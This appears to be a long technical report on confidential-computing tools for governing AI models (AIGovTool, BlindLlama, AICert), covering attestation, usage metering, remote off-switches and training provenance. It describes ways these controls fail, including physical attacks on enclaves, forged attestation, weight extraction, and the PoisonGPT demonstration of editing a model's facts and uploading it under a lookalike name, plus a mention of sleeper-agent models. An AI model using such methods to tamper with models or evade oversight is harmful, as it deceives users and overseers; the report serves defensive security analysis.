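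In 2025, researchers published two physical attacks that work on that same Xeon generation, and later work extended one of them to newer models. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms both points and repeats the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. A custodian therefore cannot solve the problem by asking the borrower to buy a newer Intel server. GPUs would not solve it either. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes scrambling the layout of weights in GPU memory, assumes that physical access can expose the weights even with confidential computing switched on. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks and side channels from the scope of its design for model owners.

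Mithril Security publicly answered worries about SGX once, after a different discovery. In August 2024, Mark Ermolov, a researcher at the security firm Positive Technologies, announced that he had extracted two of the root keys SGX depends on. Lauverjat replied for the company in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* that customers did not need to do anything, because the keys were encrypted with another key, the Global Wrapping Key, which Ermolov did not have, and the flaw affected only discontinued chips. Lauverjat added that if the situation worsened, Intel could revoke the affected processors, and clients would automatically reject their quotes. Intel also stressed in *Intel SGX Key Disclosure Claim* (2024) that the extracted key was encrypted and that few chips were affected.

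That was a fair reading in 2024, but Lauverjat acknowledged that it would no longer hold if an attacker also had the wrapping key, and so could forge Intel's attestation. On 31 March 2026 Ermolov reported extracting the wrapping key too. In *Potential Intel SGX Key Disclosure*, Intel (2026) said the problem affected only the Gemini Lake family of low-cost Pentium and Celeron chips. In a security advisory first issued in 2022 and revised for this discovery, Intel rated the problem as medium severity and told users to prevent unauthorised physical access, which a custodian can hardly do on a borrower's premises. On revocation, Intel announced only "informational changes" to its attestation service, which now points to the advisory for one of the affected chips.

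Neither of Ermolov's reports concerns the Xeon processors that AIGovTool uses. The 2025 research does, but Lauverjat's remedy, revocation, is poorly suited to it. Intel considers those attacks outside what it promises to protect against, and revoking several generations of server chips would cut off every honest customer who uses them.

A successful attack on attestation would be especially damaging here because the custodian's server sends the weights to anything that passes the check. The other two guarantees depend on the weights staying hidden, so a single failure could break all three.

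Users can also try to copy a model without attacking the enclave. In model extraction, a user collects many of the model's answers and trains a second model to imitate them. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft internet specification, points out that attesting a machine does not determine which information about a model may leave it. AIGovTool's budget helps by limiting how many answers a user can collect. But the custodian cannot read the queries, a privacy protection that would attract a hospital to the lease, so it cannot check them for suspicious patterns as it could on its own servers.

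### Requests and computation

FLI wanted the custodian to know how much computing the model was doing. AIGovTool counts requests instead. For a language model, the two can be very far apart. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a common estimate of the work involved is

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations for every token.

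| Request | Tokens | Operations | AIGovTool's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short exchange | 100 | 1.4 × 10^13 | 1 |
| A long document | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 1 |

A custodian who grants 1,000 requests may have authorised 1.4 × 10^16 operations or 100 times as many, and the usage report would be the same. The true gap is somewhat wider, because the estimate omits the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows faster than the length of the text. A user can get more from a budget without attacking the system, for example by putting twenty questions into one request.

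Counting tokens would fix most of this. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all provide token counts for each request, and that Anthropic and OpenAI report reasoning tokens separately. AIGovTool's enclave handles the whole request, so it could also count tokens, and the custodian could convert the count into operations because it knows the model's size. Because attested code would produce the count, the custodian would have more reason to trust it than a customer has to trust a cloud provider's bill.

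Even a perfect token count would cover only the leased model. The borrower could run other models on the same machine, and AIGovTool would not register them. Regulators who want to track a chip's activity, whatever software it runs, would need meters in the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that counts clock cycles or another sign of activity and signs the readings with a key unique to the device, so that an outsider can check where they came from. The paper also describes chip licences that expire after a set amount of computation, a unit that AIGovTool's budget does not use.

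In the hardware taxonomy, Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and development. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but they were built for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, then another 4 years before enough of the new chips are in use. AIGovTool avoids that delay by measuring a single program in software.

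AIGovTool's measurements have little use in current regulation, however. The thresholds Ansari surveyed in the EU, the United States and Britain all concern the computation used to train a model, and none creates a duty tied to inference. For now, the tool's reports would mainly help a custodian enforce a contract.

### Stopping the model

The off-switch is the strongest of the three guarantees. It fails closed, meaning losing contact with the custodian stops the service, at least if the enclave checks every query.

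Depending on the custodian's server makes the model less reliable for the borrower. Suppose the borrower's machine and the server each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. The machine alone would be down for about 9 hours a year. If every query needs both, the model would be unavailable for about 17.5 hours a year, even with a perfect network between them. When Mithril Security replied to Quarkslab's audit of BlindAI, it left availability for future work. Availability is more pressing for AIGovTool, because an attack that takes down the custodian's server, or the custodian's bankruptcy, would stop the model for every borrower who depends on it.

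A company might accept the risk in return for a lower price or a contract with penalties, but governments have less recourse. According to Ansari, the main objection to remote disablement is political, because whoever controls it has leverage that many states would find unacceptable. Some proposals therefore divide control among several countries, though Ansari found none worked out in detail.

In a system like AIGovTool, the effect of sharing control would depend on how many custodians had to approve the model's use. If the enclave needed approval from all of three custodians, any one of them could stop the model, deliberately or through a fault. If approval from one were enough, all three would have to withhold it to stop the model, and the model would keep running if two of their servers failed. The second rule protects the borrower much better, but a single custodian with safety concerns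 could not stop the model alone. Mithril Security would have had to choose a rule for its planned multi-party ownership, but it announced the plan without saying which it preferred.

Stopping a model also does not delete it. After a shutdown, the custodian knows only that it has itself stopped approving queries. The enclave may still be running, with the weights in its memory. If AIGovTool, like BlindAI, writes nothing to disk, that copy disappears when the borrower turns off the machine. But the custodian has no proof that the borrower has done so, because an enclave that is no longer running cannot sign anything.

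A more elaborate enclave could erase the weights and sign a statement confirming this before closing, but that would account for only one copy. To rule out others, the custodian would need to know that nobody had duplicated the enclave's contents or restored an earlier state. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) identifies protections against both, called anti-cloning and state continuity, as necessary to prevent covert copies of a model. AIGovTool's published workflow includes neither protection.

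This matters a great deal if the custodian has discovered that the model is dangerous, or if an ally has become an adversary. It may not matter much in a commercial dispute, because a borrower who cannot use the model has little reason to care about the file.

### Careless, dishonest and state borrowers

Whether AIGovTool's guarantees are good enough depends on who borrows the model. The judgements below are about its design, because Quarkslab audited only BlindAI's server and neither Mithril Security nor FLI published an independent security test of AIGovTool.

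| Guarantee | Careless borrower | Dishonest company | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden weights | Holds | Holds against ordinary access, but not reliably against physical attack | Does not hold |
| Usage reports | Hold for requests, not for computation | Hold for requests while the weights stay hidden | Do not hold |
| Off-switch | Holds | Stops the enclave, but not an extracted copy | Stops the enclave, but not an extracted copy |

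A careless borrower might leave a copy of the model on a shared drive or let an intruder into its network. AIGovTool protects against both because the borrower has no readable copy of the model. An up-to-date version would protect the model better than handing over the weights and relying on a contract.

The protection is closer to a deterrent if the company is dishonest. According to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*, an ordinary business could afford the equipment for the 2025 attacks. The company would still need specialist skill, and it would have to break into the hardware deliberately, which is much harder to explain in court than a stray copy of a file. A custodian could strengthen its position by placing the server in a data centre run by a third party that both sides trust. This would restore the assumption behind cloud designs such as *C8s*, but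 the borrower would no longer have the machine on its premises.

A state can keep the machine behind its own borders, refuse inspections and work on the hardware for years. Ansari examined 20 inference-time mechanisms, including off-switches and enclave attestation, and found none adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. O'Gara and colleagues say that hardware mechanisms must be protected against tampering, possibly even by states, before governments can rely on them.

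FLI's example of the United States leasing models to its allies falls into this category. For such cases, Ansari argues that hardware should aim to reveal tampering, much as nuclear inspectors detect violations, because preventing it is unrealistic. AIGovTool doesn't meet that lower standard either. An SGX quote identifies the software and the state of the platform's updates, but it doesn't show whether someone has opened the server. The United States could stop the enclave on an ally's premises at any time, but it would have to trust the ally's assurance that no other copy of the model existed.

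## BlindLlama: using TPMs to cover graphics chips

SGX limited BlindAI and AIGovTool to CPUs, which were too slow for large language models. In mid-2023, around the time Mithril Security started work on AIGovTool, it also began building a system that could use GPUs.

The obvious replacement was a GPU with confidential computing built in, but the company could not get one. Mithril Security had planned to put its new system, BlindLlama, online in early September 2023. Microsoft's *Preview* (2023) announced a trial of cloud machines with such GPUs on 15 November 2023, and Hande's *General Availability* (2024) announced their full release on 24 September 2024. BlindLlama therefore runs on ordinary GPUs and uses a vTPM to prove which software the machine has loaded. AICert applies the same method to training.

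### A machine without a login

BlindLlama keeps administrators out by removing every way into the machine and then proving that it has done so, whereas an enclave shields its memory from them. Mithril Security's *Hardened systems* describes a server with little or no logging to outside services and without SSH, the usual tool for logging in remotely. The operating system runs entirely in memory, so users' data does not end up on a disk.

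The most detailed public description is Mithril Security's *Quick tour for BlindLlama-v2 OpenAI* (2023), which covers a second version that OpenAI helped to fund. It works as follows:

1. The AI provider builds a small operating system, Mithril OS, with no way to log in. The model, the server software and some of the network rules go on a separate application disk.
2. The provider calculates the measurements that a correct machine should report. PCRs 0 to 3 cover the firmware, and PCR 4 covers the kernel and the system files that load with it. PCRs 12 and 13 must be zero, which rules out extra kernel options and system extensions. A single "root hash" covers every file on the application disk.
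3. The provider starts a virtual machine with an Nvidia A100 GPU on Azure. The vTPM records the measurements during the boot, and the application disk's root hash goes into PCR 15.
4. The user's client requests a quote, checks that it comes from a genuine vTPM and compares its values with the expected ones.
5. If everything matches, the client opens an attested TLS connection and sends the prompt.

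Suppose an administrator rebuilds the operating system with SSH switched on so they can log in later and read prompts. The system files now have a different hash, so PCR 4 changes and the client does not connect.

The same check covers the network rules. The company wanted to let data into the machine but let nothing out except the model's answer to the user. The published rules are a little looser. They allow DNS queries, which computers use to look up internet addresses, and malicious software could smuggle a prompt out as a series of made-up addresses. They also accept incoming traffic from any sender that uses port 53, the DNS port. Neither gap exposes data by itself, because an attacker would also need a flaw in the measured software.

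The machine can also contact Azure's metadata service to fetch text that the cloud account's owner has attached to the machine. The owner here is the AI provider, which BlindLlama is supposed to keep out. The quick tour does not list this text among the things the vTPM measures, so the software has to treat it as potentially hostile.

### BlindChat

Most people encountered BlindLlama through BlindChat, a chat assistant that works in a web browser. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing BlindChat, an open-source and privacy-by-design Conversational AI fully in-browser* (2023), the first version ran a model with 783 million parameters on the user's own computer instead of a server. Millet, in *BlindChat*, reported more than 1,000 users in the first few weeks, but the service was slow, and 30% of users tried it on phones, most of which could not run the model.

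The company launched the server version in November 2023, according to Product Hunt. It used BlindLlama to run Llama 2 70B, an open Meta model with 70 billion parameters, far larger than any model BlindAI could serve at a useful speed. Millet called BlindChat a showcase and kept it free until at least January 2024.

### What the vTPM gives up

Prompts reach BlindLlama encrypted, but the machine decrypts them into ordinary memory and passes them to an ordinary GPU. The cloud provider's hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, can copy a virtual machine's memory, including the decrypted prompts. Millet acknowledged this weakness in *Choosing your GPU stack to deploy Confidential AI* and recommended the vTPM version only to customers who trust their cloud provider.

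The GPU adds a second gap. Because it signs nothing itself, a user has no evidence that it is genuine or that it handles data properly.

The vTPM is also software provided by Azure's hypervisor. A physical TPM is a separate component that the hypervisor cannot easily imitate, but Microsoft could make a vTPM report false measurements. Mithril Security's *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* therefore lists the cloud provider's hardware and hypervisor among the things users still have to trust.

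The last column of the table describes machines that use confidential computing on both the CPU and the GPU.

| Must the user trust… | SGX | vTPM with an ordinary GPU | Confidential CPU and GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| the AI provider's administrators? | No, if the measured code is sound | No, if the measured system shuts them out | No, if the measured system shuts them out |
| the cloud operator? | No | Yes | Not to keep out of memory, but often for attestation |
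| the CPU maker? | Yes, Intel | Yes, though it signs no evidence | Yes, AMD or Intel |
| the GPU maker? | No GPU involved | Yes, though it signs no evidence | Yes, Nvidia |
| whoever can physically reach the machine? | Yes, if they are skilled | Yes | Yes, if they are skilled |
| whoever reviewed the code? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The vTPM is still useful to a hospital that keeps its records on Azure, because the hospital already trusts Microsoft and BlindLlama spares it from also having to trust a startup. Mithril Security's *Welcome to BlindLlama!* compared the protection to that of Azure's own OpenAI service. The vTPM doesn't help a government that wants to keep its data from an American cloud company.

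The vTPM doesn't help AIGovTool in its main scenario either, because a borrower that runs the model on its own machine also controls the hypervisor and could copy the weights from memory or fake the vTPM. AIGovTool would need the confidential hardware in the last column, even though that hardware has physical weaknesses.

### The promise about administrators

Mithril Security wrote in *Confidential and trustable AI solutions* that "not even our admins can access user data." Millet made the same promise when launching BlindChat and recommended it for confidential corporate data. The promise held more fully in some versions than in others.

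BlindLlama's first release was "not attestable", according to Mithril Security's roadmap, so an administrator could have replaced the server with one that saved every prompt without users noticing. The company disclosed this and told users not to send confidential information. It planned to add attestation in October 2023 and to have a version ready for an audit in December.

At first, BlindLlama's attestation could not prove that the TPM's key was genuine. Huynh wrote in *Introducing BlindLlama, Zero-Trust AI APIs With Privacy Guarantees & Traceability* that the cloud provider endorsed the TPM's signature, but Mithril Security's *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)* warned that Azure had not yet signed any endorsement of the key. Without that endorsement, an administrator could run an imitation vTPM, feed it the expected measurements and sign a convincing quote.

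Microsoft later supplied a root certificate, which lets anyone check that a quote comes from one of Azure's vTPMs. Millet gave this as the reason for choosing Azure. Some other cloud providers gave the necessary public key only to the owner of the virtual machine, the person a user would be trying to check.

BlindChat users faced a further risk because the web page's code came from the company's server. A dishonest administrator could send them a page that showed a successful check without making one. In the summer of 2024, Millet was still promising a version of BlindChat with "inspectable attestation", which suggests that users of the existing version could not examine the proof themselves.

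The promise is most credible for BlindLlama-v2 when users build the client from the published code. To break it, an administrator would then need Microsoft's help or a flaw in the measured system, and the measurements would not reveal such a flaw. Mithril Security had promised penetration testing and a full audit report. Its later documentation cited only Quarkslab's audit of BlindAI and still warned against sending confidential data. OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) fairly described the project as a "proof-of-concept".

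### Confidential computing reaches the GPU

Hardware that closes the two memory gaps is now commercially available. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX encrypt the memory of an entire virtual machine. Microsoft's *Confidential VM FAQ* states that neither Azure's administrators nor its hypervisor can directly read that memory. According to Microsoft Tech Community, when such a machine has an Nvidia H100 in confidential mode, the protection extends to the GPU's memory and to the channel between the CPU and GPU.

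*Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes a prototype that lets users check both chips. The server uses factory-installed keys to prove that its SEV-SNP processor and H100 are genuine and in confidential mode. The client also compares the hash of the virtual machine's software with a published value, much as BlindLlama's client does, and only then sends its encrypted prompts.

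Millet said this protection reduces computing throughput by less than 5% in most cases. Mithril Security added support for SEV-SNP to its operating system but had not released that code when Millet described it.

The cloud provider usually keeps some influence over the proof. *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, 2025) compared Amazon, Microsoft and Google on three criteria: whether outsiders can inspect and rebuild the virtual machine's firmware, whether the vTPM runs inside the protected machine, and whether customers can fetch the raw evidence directly. None met all three, and Microsoft met only the second. On Azure's confidential machines, the processor signs a report that covers the vTPM. This is a clear improvement on the kind of vTPM BlindLlama used, but customers still cannot rebuild the firmware to see what it does.

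By 2026 confidential inference on GPUs was a commercial product. The AI company Cohere sells a service that runs on Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode, described in its *Confidential Computing Primer*. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source system that attests an Intel TDX processor and an H100 together and keeps a tamper-proof public log of the software. Confidential computing is harder on large clusters. In *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, Egan (2025) listed secure connections between chips, efficient attestation and key management among the problems that still needed work.

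### What auditors found in WhatsApp

WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, gives a good idea of how this technology fares in a large deployment. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta cannot read them, but its feature for summarising them needs a model that can. Meta built Private Processing for this feature, using SEV-SNP processors and Nvidia's confidential GPUs. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) set a goal very close to Mithril Security's, that not even Meta should be able to see the data.

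Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025, with full access to the source code. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reported 28 issues, eight of them high-severity.

Some of the worst flaws came from inputs that the measurement did not cover. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, published by Trail of Bits in April 2026, describes a configuration file that the protected machine loaded after the hardware had taken its measurement. An insider at Meta could have added a line to the file that made the machine load malicious code, which could then have copied every message to another server. The attestation would still have looked correct. The hypervisor could also have given the machine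 a false description of its hardware, including invented devices with permission to read protected memory.

Other flaws came from missing checks. WhatsApp's app relied on the processor's firmware to report its own security updates, so compromised old firmware could pass as new. The app also accepted old attestations, so an attacker who broke into one protected machine and stole its keys could have replayed its attestation indefinitely from a fake server. The protected machine also did not verify the GPU's attestation.

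In its published design, BlindLlama also reads text that its owner supplies but that is missing from the list of measurements. Its documentation describes a proof file that the server prepares and the client verifies, but does not mention a random challenge from the client to show that the proof is fresh. An auditor would have to test whether an attacker could exploit the unmeasured text or reuse an old proof.

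Meta fixed all the flaws described above before launch. It now restricts what the configuration file can contain, includes the hardware description in the measurement, checks update levels against AMD's certificates, ties each attestation to a single connection and verifies the GPUs. Meta resolved 16 of the 28 total issues and partly resolved four. It left eight open, all of low or informational severity, and gave its reasons for each.

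Two of the partly resolved issues were high-severity. Meta records which processors it uses in a public log, but outsiders cannot confirm that Meta has custody of those chips and that nobody has tampered with them. Outsiders also cannot rebuild the system's software from source code to confirm that it matches the measurements. Mithril Security had published BlindLlama-v2's source code and build scripts, so on this point its prototype was easier to inspect than Meta's system for WhatsApp.

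## AICert: binding a model to its training data and code

Mithril Security began arguing for AICert a year before releasing it. In July 2023, in a demonstration called PoisonGPT, the company put a doctored language model on Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, to show how easily a bad model could pass for a good one.

### PoisonGPT

The company started from GPT-J-6B, an open model with about 6 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI had trained. *PoisonGPT* describes how Huynh and Jade Hardouin, the company's developer relations engineer, changed a single fact in the model. They used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a published technique for altering what a trained model states about one subject. When a user asked who first set foot on the Moon, the altered model named Yuri Gagarin, the Soviet cosmonaut who was the first person in space. It answered other questions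 much as before.

Huynh and Hardouin then tested the original and altered models on ToxiGen, a benchmark for recognising hateful language. The models' accuracy differed by 0.1%, so a library that screened uploads with ToxiGen would have accepted both or neither. However, ToxiGen is a weak test of whether benchmarks can detect the alteration, because there is no reason to expect a false fact about the Moon to affect how a model judges hateful language. Huynh and Hardouin gave no score from a benchmark of factual knowledge. Their broader argument is that no benchmark can cover everything and an attacker can pick a fact it leaves out, which doesn't depend on any particular score.

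The company uploaded the model under the name EleuterAI, which drops the "h" from the real group's name, EleutherAI. Huynh and Hardouin admitted that this half of the attack is easy to defend against. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload models under its name, so the trick works only on users who mistype the name.

According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but did not mention that the model would give a false answer. People downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled the page for breaking its rules on deceptive content.

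Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told Vice that the company agreed provenance was important, but said Mithril Security's framing served as an advertisement. Vice also called the project a promotional stunt, and Mithril Security's article ends with an invitation to join the AICert waiting list. Huynh replied that the people who downloaded the model almost certainly knew about the alteration. Mithril Security had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but had not mentioned the upload, and Huynh conceded that more coordination would have been useful.

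A Hugging Face spokesperson also suggested safer file formats, according to Tech Newsday's *Mithril Security employs AI model to spread misinformation*. Such formats stop a model file from running hidden code when someone opens it. They would not have helped against PoisonGPT, because its falsehood was in the weights and would have survived in any format.

In November 2023, MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government, announced that it had added the PoisonGPT demonstration to the case studies in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems (MITRE, 2023).

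### Altered copies and dishonest publishers

In *AICert v1.0*, Millet opens the case for AICert with PoisonGPT, presenting the tool as the company's answer to the risk it had exposed a year earlier. PoisonGPT is an imperfect example of the need for AICert, because it was an altered copy of a public model. Anyone could have detected the change by comparing its hash with that of EleutherAI's original, without knowing how either model was trained.

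Digital signatures can make that comparison routine. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) proposes that publishers sign the models they upload. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a software library for signing models, built with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Under this scheme, Mithril Security could have signed its upload as EleuterAI but not as EleutherAI.

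A signature identifies the publisher and shows that nobody has changed the file since it was signed, but it gives no information about the training. Millet's other example, Anthropic's sleeper agent, therefore makes a better case for AICert. A developer who trained a model to misbehave after its evaluation could truthfully sign it, and an outsider would have little hope of finding the problem without a reliable record of the training data.

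AICert 1.0 could not have certified GPT-J in any case. EleutherAI trained that model from scratch, and AICert covers only fine-tuning.

### Why retraining cannot check a bill of materials

A bill of materials lists the parts of a manufactured product or the components of a program. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists the data, code and starting model used to produce a set of weights. Governments had begun to take an interest in AIBOMs. Aguirre and Millet mention that in November 2023 the US Army asked for information about them for Project Linchpin, one of its AI programmes.

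With ordinary software, a sceptic can sometimes check the list by compiling the published source code and seeing whether it produces exactly the same program. Repeating a training run is seldom conclusive, because randomness can produce different weights from the same code and data. Huynh and Hardouin illustrate this in *Open Source Is Crucial for AI Transparency but Needs More Tooling* with Alice, who says how she trained a model, and Bob, who repeats the training. If Bob got the same model, that would all but prove Alice's claim, but a different model would not refute it.

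Some of the randomness is deliberate, such as shuffling the data. The rest comes from the hardware. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs, and the order can change the result because the computer rounds after each addition. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Differences of this size can grow over thousands of training steps, so the two sets of weights no longer match.

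The other obstacle is cost. Huynh and Hardouin cite an estimate of $5 million for repeating the training of Llama 65B, a Meta model from 2023.

They call reproducing a model "quasi-impossible", which is too strong for small training runs. Engineers can fix the random choices and force the GPU to add numbers in a set order, which usually slows training. They can then often repeat a short run exactly on the same hardware and software. But Alice would have had to set this up before she started training.

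Bob could also accept an approximate match. Huynh and Hardouin describe a method where Alice saves copies of the model at intervals during training, and Bob repeats only a few short stretches to check that he ends up close to her next copy. He can also test whether the model has partly memorised a sample of the data she listed. These checks can expose a largely invented training history, but they are less good at ruling out a small amount of extra data, which may be all an attacker needs in fine-tuning.

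Cryptographers have another approach, the zero-knowledge proof, which would convince Bob mathematically without showing him the data, but it is very slow. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) cites a system that took 72 seconds to train a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and prove a single pass through about 262,000 records with 1,024 attributes each. That model has about a thousand parameters, roughly a millionth as many as the small language model in AICert's example.

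The remaining option is to record the training as it happens, on a machine that the builder cannot tamper with. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman et al., 2026) describes a platform that does this without special hardware. It accepts a customer's data and settings but not their code, and it signs a record of every run. Verifiers have to trust the platform's operator. AICert lets the builder rent the machine and uses a vTPM to show which software was running, so verifiers have to trust Azure and the measured system image, but not the builder.

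### A fine-tuning run, step by step

The Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security presented AICert in a joint article on 23 July 2024, and Millet announced it as version 1.0 on the company's blog. Mithril Security had created the public repository, *AICert* (2023), on 4 July 2023 and had last changed the code on 25 June 2024.

AICert consists of a system image, a server inside that image, a command-line tool for the builder, and a Python library for verifiers. The image is based on Mithril OS, the locked-down operating system from BlindLlama. Axolotl, an existing open-source program for fine-tuning language models, does the training.

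The repository's example fine-tunes TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions paired with suitable answers. The default machine is an Azure server with an Nvidia A100 GPU. The run goes as follows:

1. The builder runs a script that creates the system image and uploads it to Azure. The image already contains the AICert server and Axolotl. The script also writes the image's expected measurements to files for the client. The builder can reuse the image for later runs.
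2. The builder writes a configuration file that names the model, the dataset and the training settings, then enters the command `aicert finetune`. The client starts the Azure machine from the image, and the vTPM measures the firmware and operating system during the boot, in the same registers as in BlindLlama.
3. The AICert server puts a hash of its TLS certificate into PCR 15. The client requests a quote and compares it with the expected measurements. If they match, it opens an attested TLS connection and sends the configuration.
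4. The server downloads TinyLlama and the Alpaca examples in exactly the versions that the configuration specifies.
5. The server hashes these inputs into PCR 14.
6. The server builds a container, a sealed package of software and files, around the inputs. Axolotl fine-tunes TinyLlama inside it with no connection to the outside.
7. The server hashes the fine-tuned weights into PCR 8.
8. The vTPM signs a quote that covers all these registers. The client receives the new model and a file called `attestation.json`, which is the AIBOM.

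The record is hard to falsify because the inputs go into PCR 14 before training starts. A builder could not replace the dataset's entry afterwards without restarting the machine and losing the run.

Step 4 depends on version numbers that nobody can reassign. In the example, the configuration gives TinyLlama's name followed by `@sha1:` and a 40-character hash, which identifies one version in the model's history on Hugging Face. The dataset has its own hash. A name alone would not be enough, because the owner of a page can replace its files. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone can register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and upload new files under it. With a fixed version, the server either gets the intended files or fails to find them.

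Step 6 keeps the record complete by blocking internet access during training. Otherwise, Axolotl might load a file that was never recorded in PCR 14. Without internet access, the builder also has to add the dataset's file name to the configuration so that Axolotl can find it on the local disk.

The published network rules do not fully explain how steps 4 and 6 fit together. The repository prints the rules for the machine itself, which are nearly identical to BlindLlama's and would block downloads from Hugging Face. It mentions separate rules for the containers but does not print them, so the download presumably goes through a container with wider access than Axolotl's. To confirm this, a verifier has to find the container rules in the code.

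Because the server fetches the inputs itself, AICert works only with data publicly available online, a limit Aguirre and Millet acknowledge. For example, a hospital could not use version 1.0 to certify a model it had fine-tuned on patients' records.

### What AICert records about the training itself

Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* says the tool does not slow training. The company published no timings, but the claim is plausible because the vTPM operates only before and after training.

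Vandendriessche and colleagues say that AICert strongly protects the platform's integrity but gives only "coarse runtime visibility". The attestation quote identifies the inputs and outputs of the run, and the builder's configuration adds the settings, but the registers do not record each training step.

The AIBOM also reports how much computation the run used. Mithril Security takes this figure from the training library and argues that it is more accurate than the usual upper bound, which multiplies the GPU's top speed by the length of the run. The difference can be large. Training takes roughly three times as many operations per token as inference, or

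operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If the 2,000 examples average 100 tokens and Axolotl goes through them once, training covers 200,000 tokens and takes about 1.3 × 10^15 operations. An A100 can perform up to 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second in the number format developers commonly use for training. If the run took five minutes, much of it spent loading files, the upper bound would be about 9.4 × 10^16 operations, some 70 times the training estimate.

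The library's figure is a software estimate that the GPU does not sign. But a builder could not simply enter a lower number, because the library is part of the image that the vTPM measured.

### What the verify command leaves to the user

Anyone who receives the model and its AIBOM can run `aicert verify`. The command checks the machine and prints the model, dataset, settings and computation, but it does not decide whether these are the right ones. In the TinyLlama example, the work divides like this:

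| Item | Where AICert records it | What the command does | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the quote | Signature on the quote | Checks that it comes from a genuine TPM | Nothing |
| Firmware | PCRs 0–3 | Compares with expected values | Nothing |
| Operating system and network rules | PCR 4 | Compares with expected value | Nothing |
| Extra kernel options and system extensions | PCRs 12 and 13 | Checks that both are zero | Nothing |
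| Axolotl and the AICert server | Container identifiers | Compares with expected identifiers | Nothing |
| TinyLlama and the Alpaca examples | PCR 14 | Prints the details | Compare the hashes with those of the intended versions |
| Fine-tuned weights | PCR 8 | Prints the details | Hash the received file and compare |
| Server's TLS certificate | PCR 15 | Has no expected value | Compare by hand |

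The row for the fine-tuned weights is the easiest to overlook. A builder could complete an honest run, edit the finished model with ROME, and publish it with the genuine AIBOM. Every automatic check would succeed because the machine did run the expected software. The user would detect the fraud only by hashing the downloaded file and finding that it doesn't match the hash in the AIBOM. A user who stopped at the success message could install a tampered model like PoisonGPT that came with a valid certificate.

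Comparing the inputs is harder than the table suggests, because a PCR combines their hashes into a single value. Suppose TinyLlama's hash is 12 and the dataset's is 85, and the PCR uses the toy hash function from the TPM example, which returns the remainder after division by 97. PCR 14 starts at 00. Appending the model's hash gives 0012, which hashes to 12, and appending the dataset's hash then gives 1285, which hashes to 24. The user sees 24 in the signed quote, which matches neither of the hashes they know. To check it, they need the separate entries in the right order so that they can repeat the calculation and confirm that the result is 24.

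The printed details can supply those entries, but they are trustworthy only if someone has done that calculation. Otherwise a builder could change the dataset's name in `attestation.json` without changing the signed registers. Mithril Security's documentation tells users to compare the entries with known hashes and does not mention repeating the calculation. The command may well do it automatically, but a user would have to read the client's code to find out.

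The automatic checks in turn depend on the expected values. Under the repository's instructions, the builder creates both the image and the files of expected measurements. A verifier who accepts those files without checking them lets the builder define what counts as a correct machine. To avoid this, the verifier has to build the image from the published code or get the values from someone else. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* points out that no public database of known-good TPM measurements has ever existed, though TPMs have been standard for twenty years.

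AICert's file format is another obstacle. Two existing standards for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models, and AIBoMGen produces its records in CycloneDX. Vandendriessche and colleagues note that AICert uses its own format. This matters little to someone running `aicert verify` once, but a company that wants to check every model automatically before use would have to write separate software for AICert's files. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose this kind of automatic check, using a checkpoint that examines the evidence for claims about a model.

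### Where the documentation is unclear

Mithril's documentation is inconsistent about which registers AICert uses. The introduction to the attestation guide says that AICert puts the inputs and the final weights into "the last two PCRs", but the guide later assigns the inputs to PCR 14 and the outputs to PCR 8. A PC's TPM has 24 registers, numbered from 0, so the last two would be 22 and 23. The phrase may instead refer to 14 and 15, the last two that keep their contents until a restart. It may also be left over from an earlier design, since Huynh and Hardouin wrote in 2023 that the weights would go into "the last PCR".

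The attestation guide lists PCRs 8, 14 and 15 among the registers that users must check by hand, but describes only the first two. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* states that PCR 15 holds the hash of the server's certificate. The builder's client can use this hash during the run to confirm that it is connected to the measured machine. A later verifier never connects to that server, and neither page specifies what to compare the hash with. Confusingly, BlindLlama-v2 uses PCR 15 for the root hash of its application disk instead.

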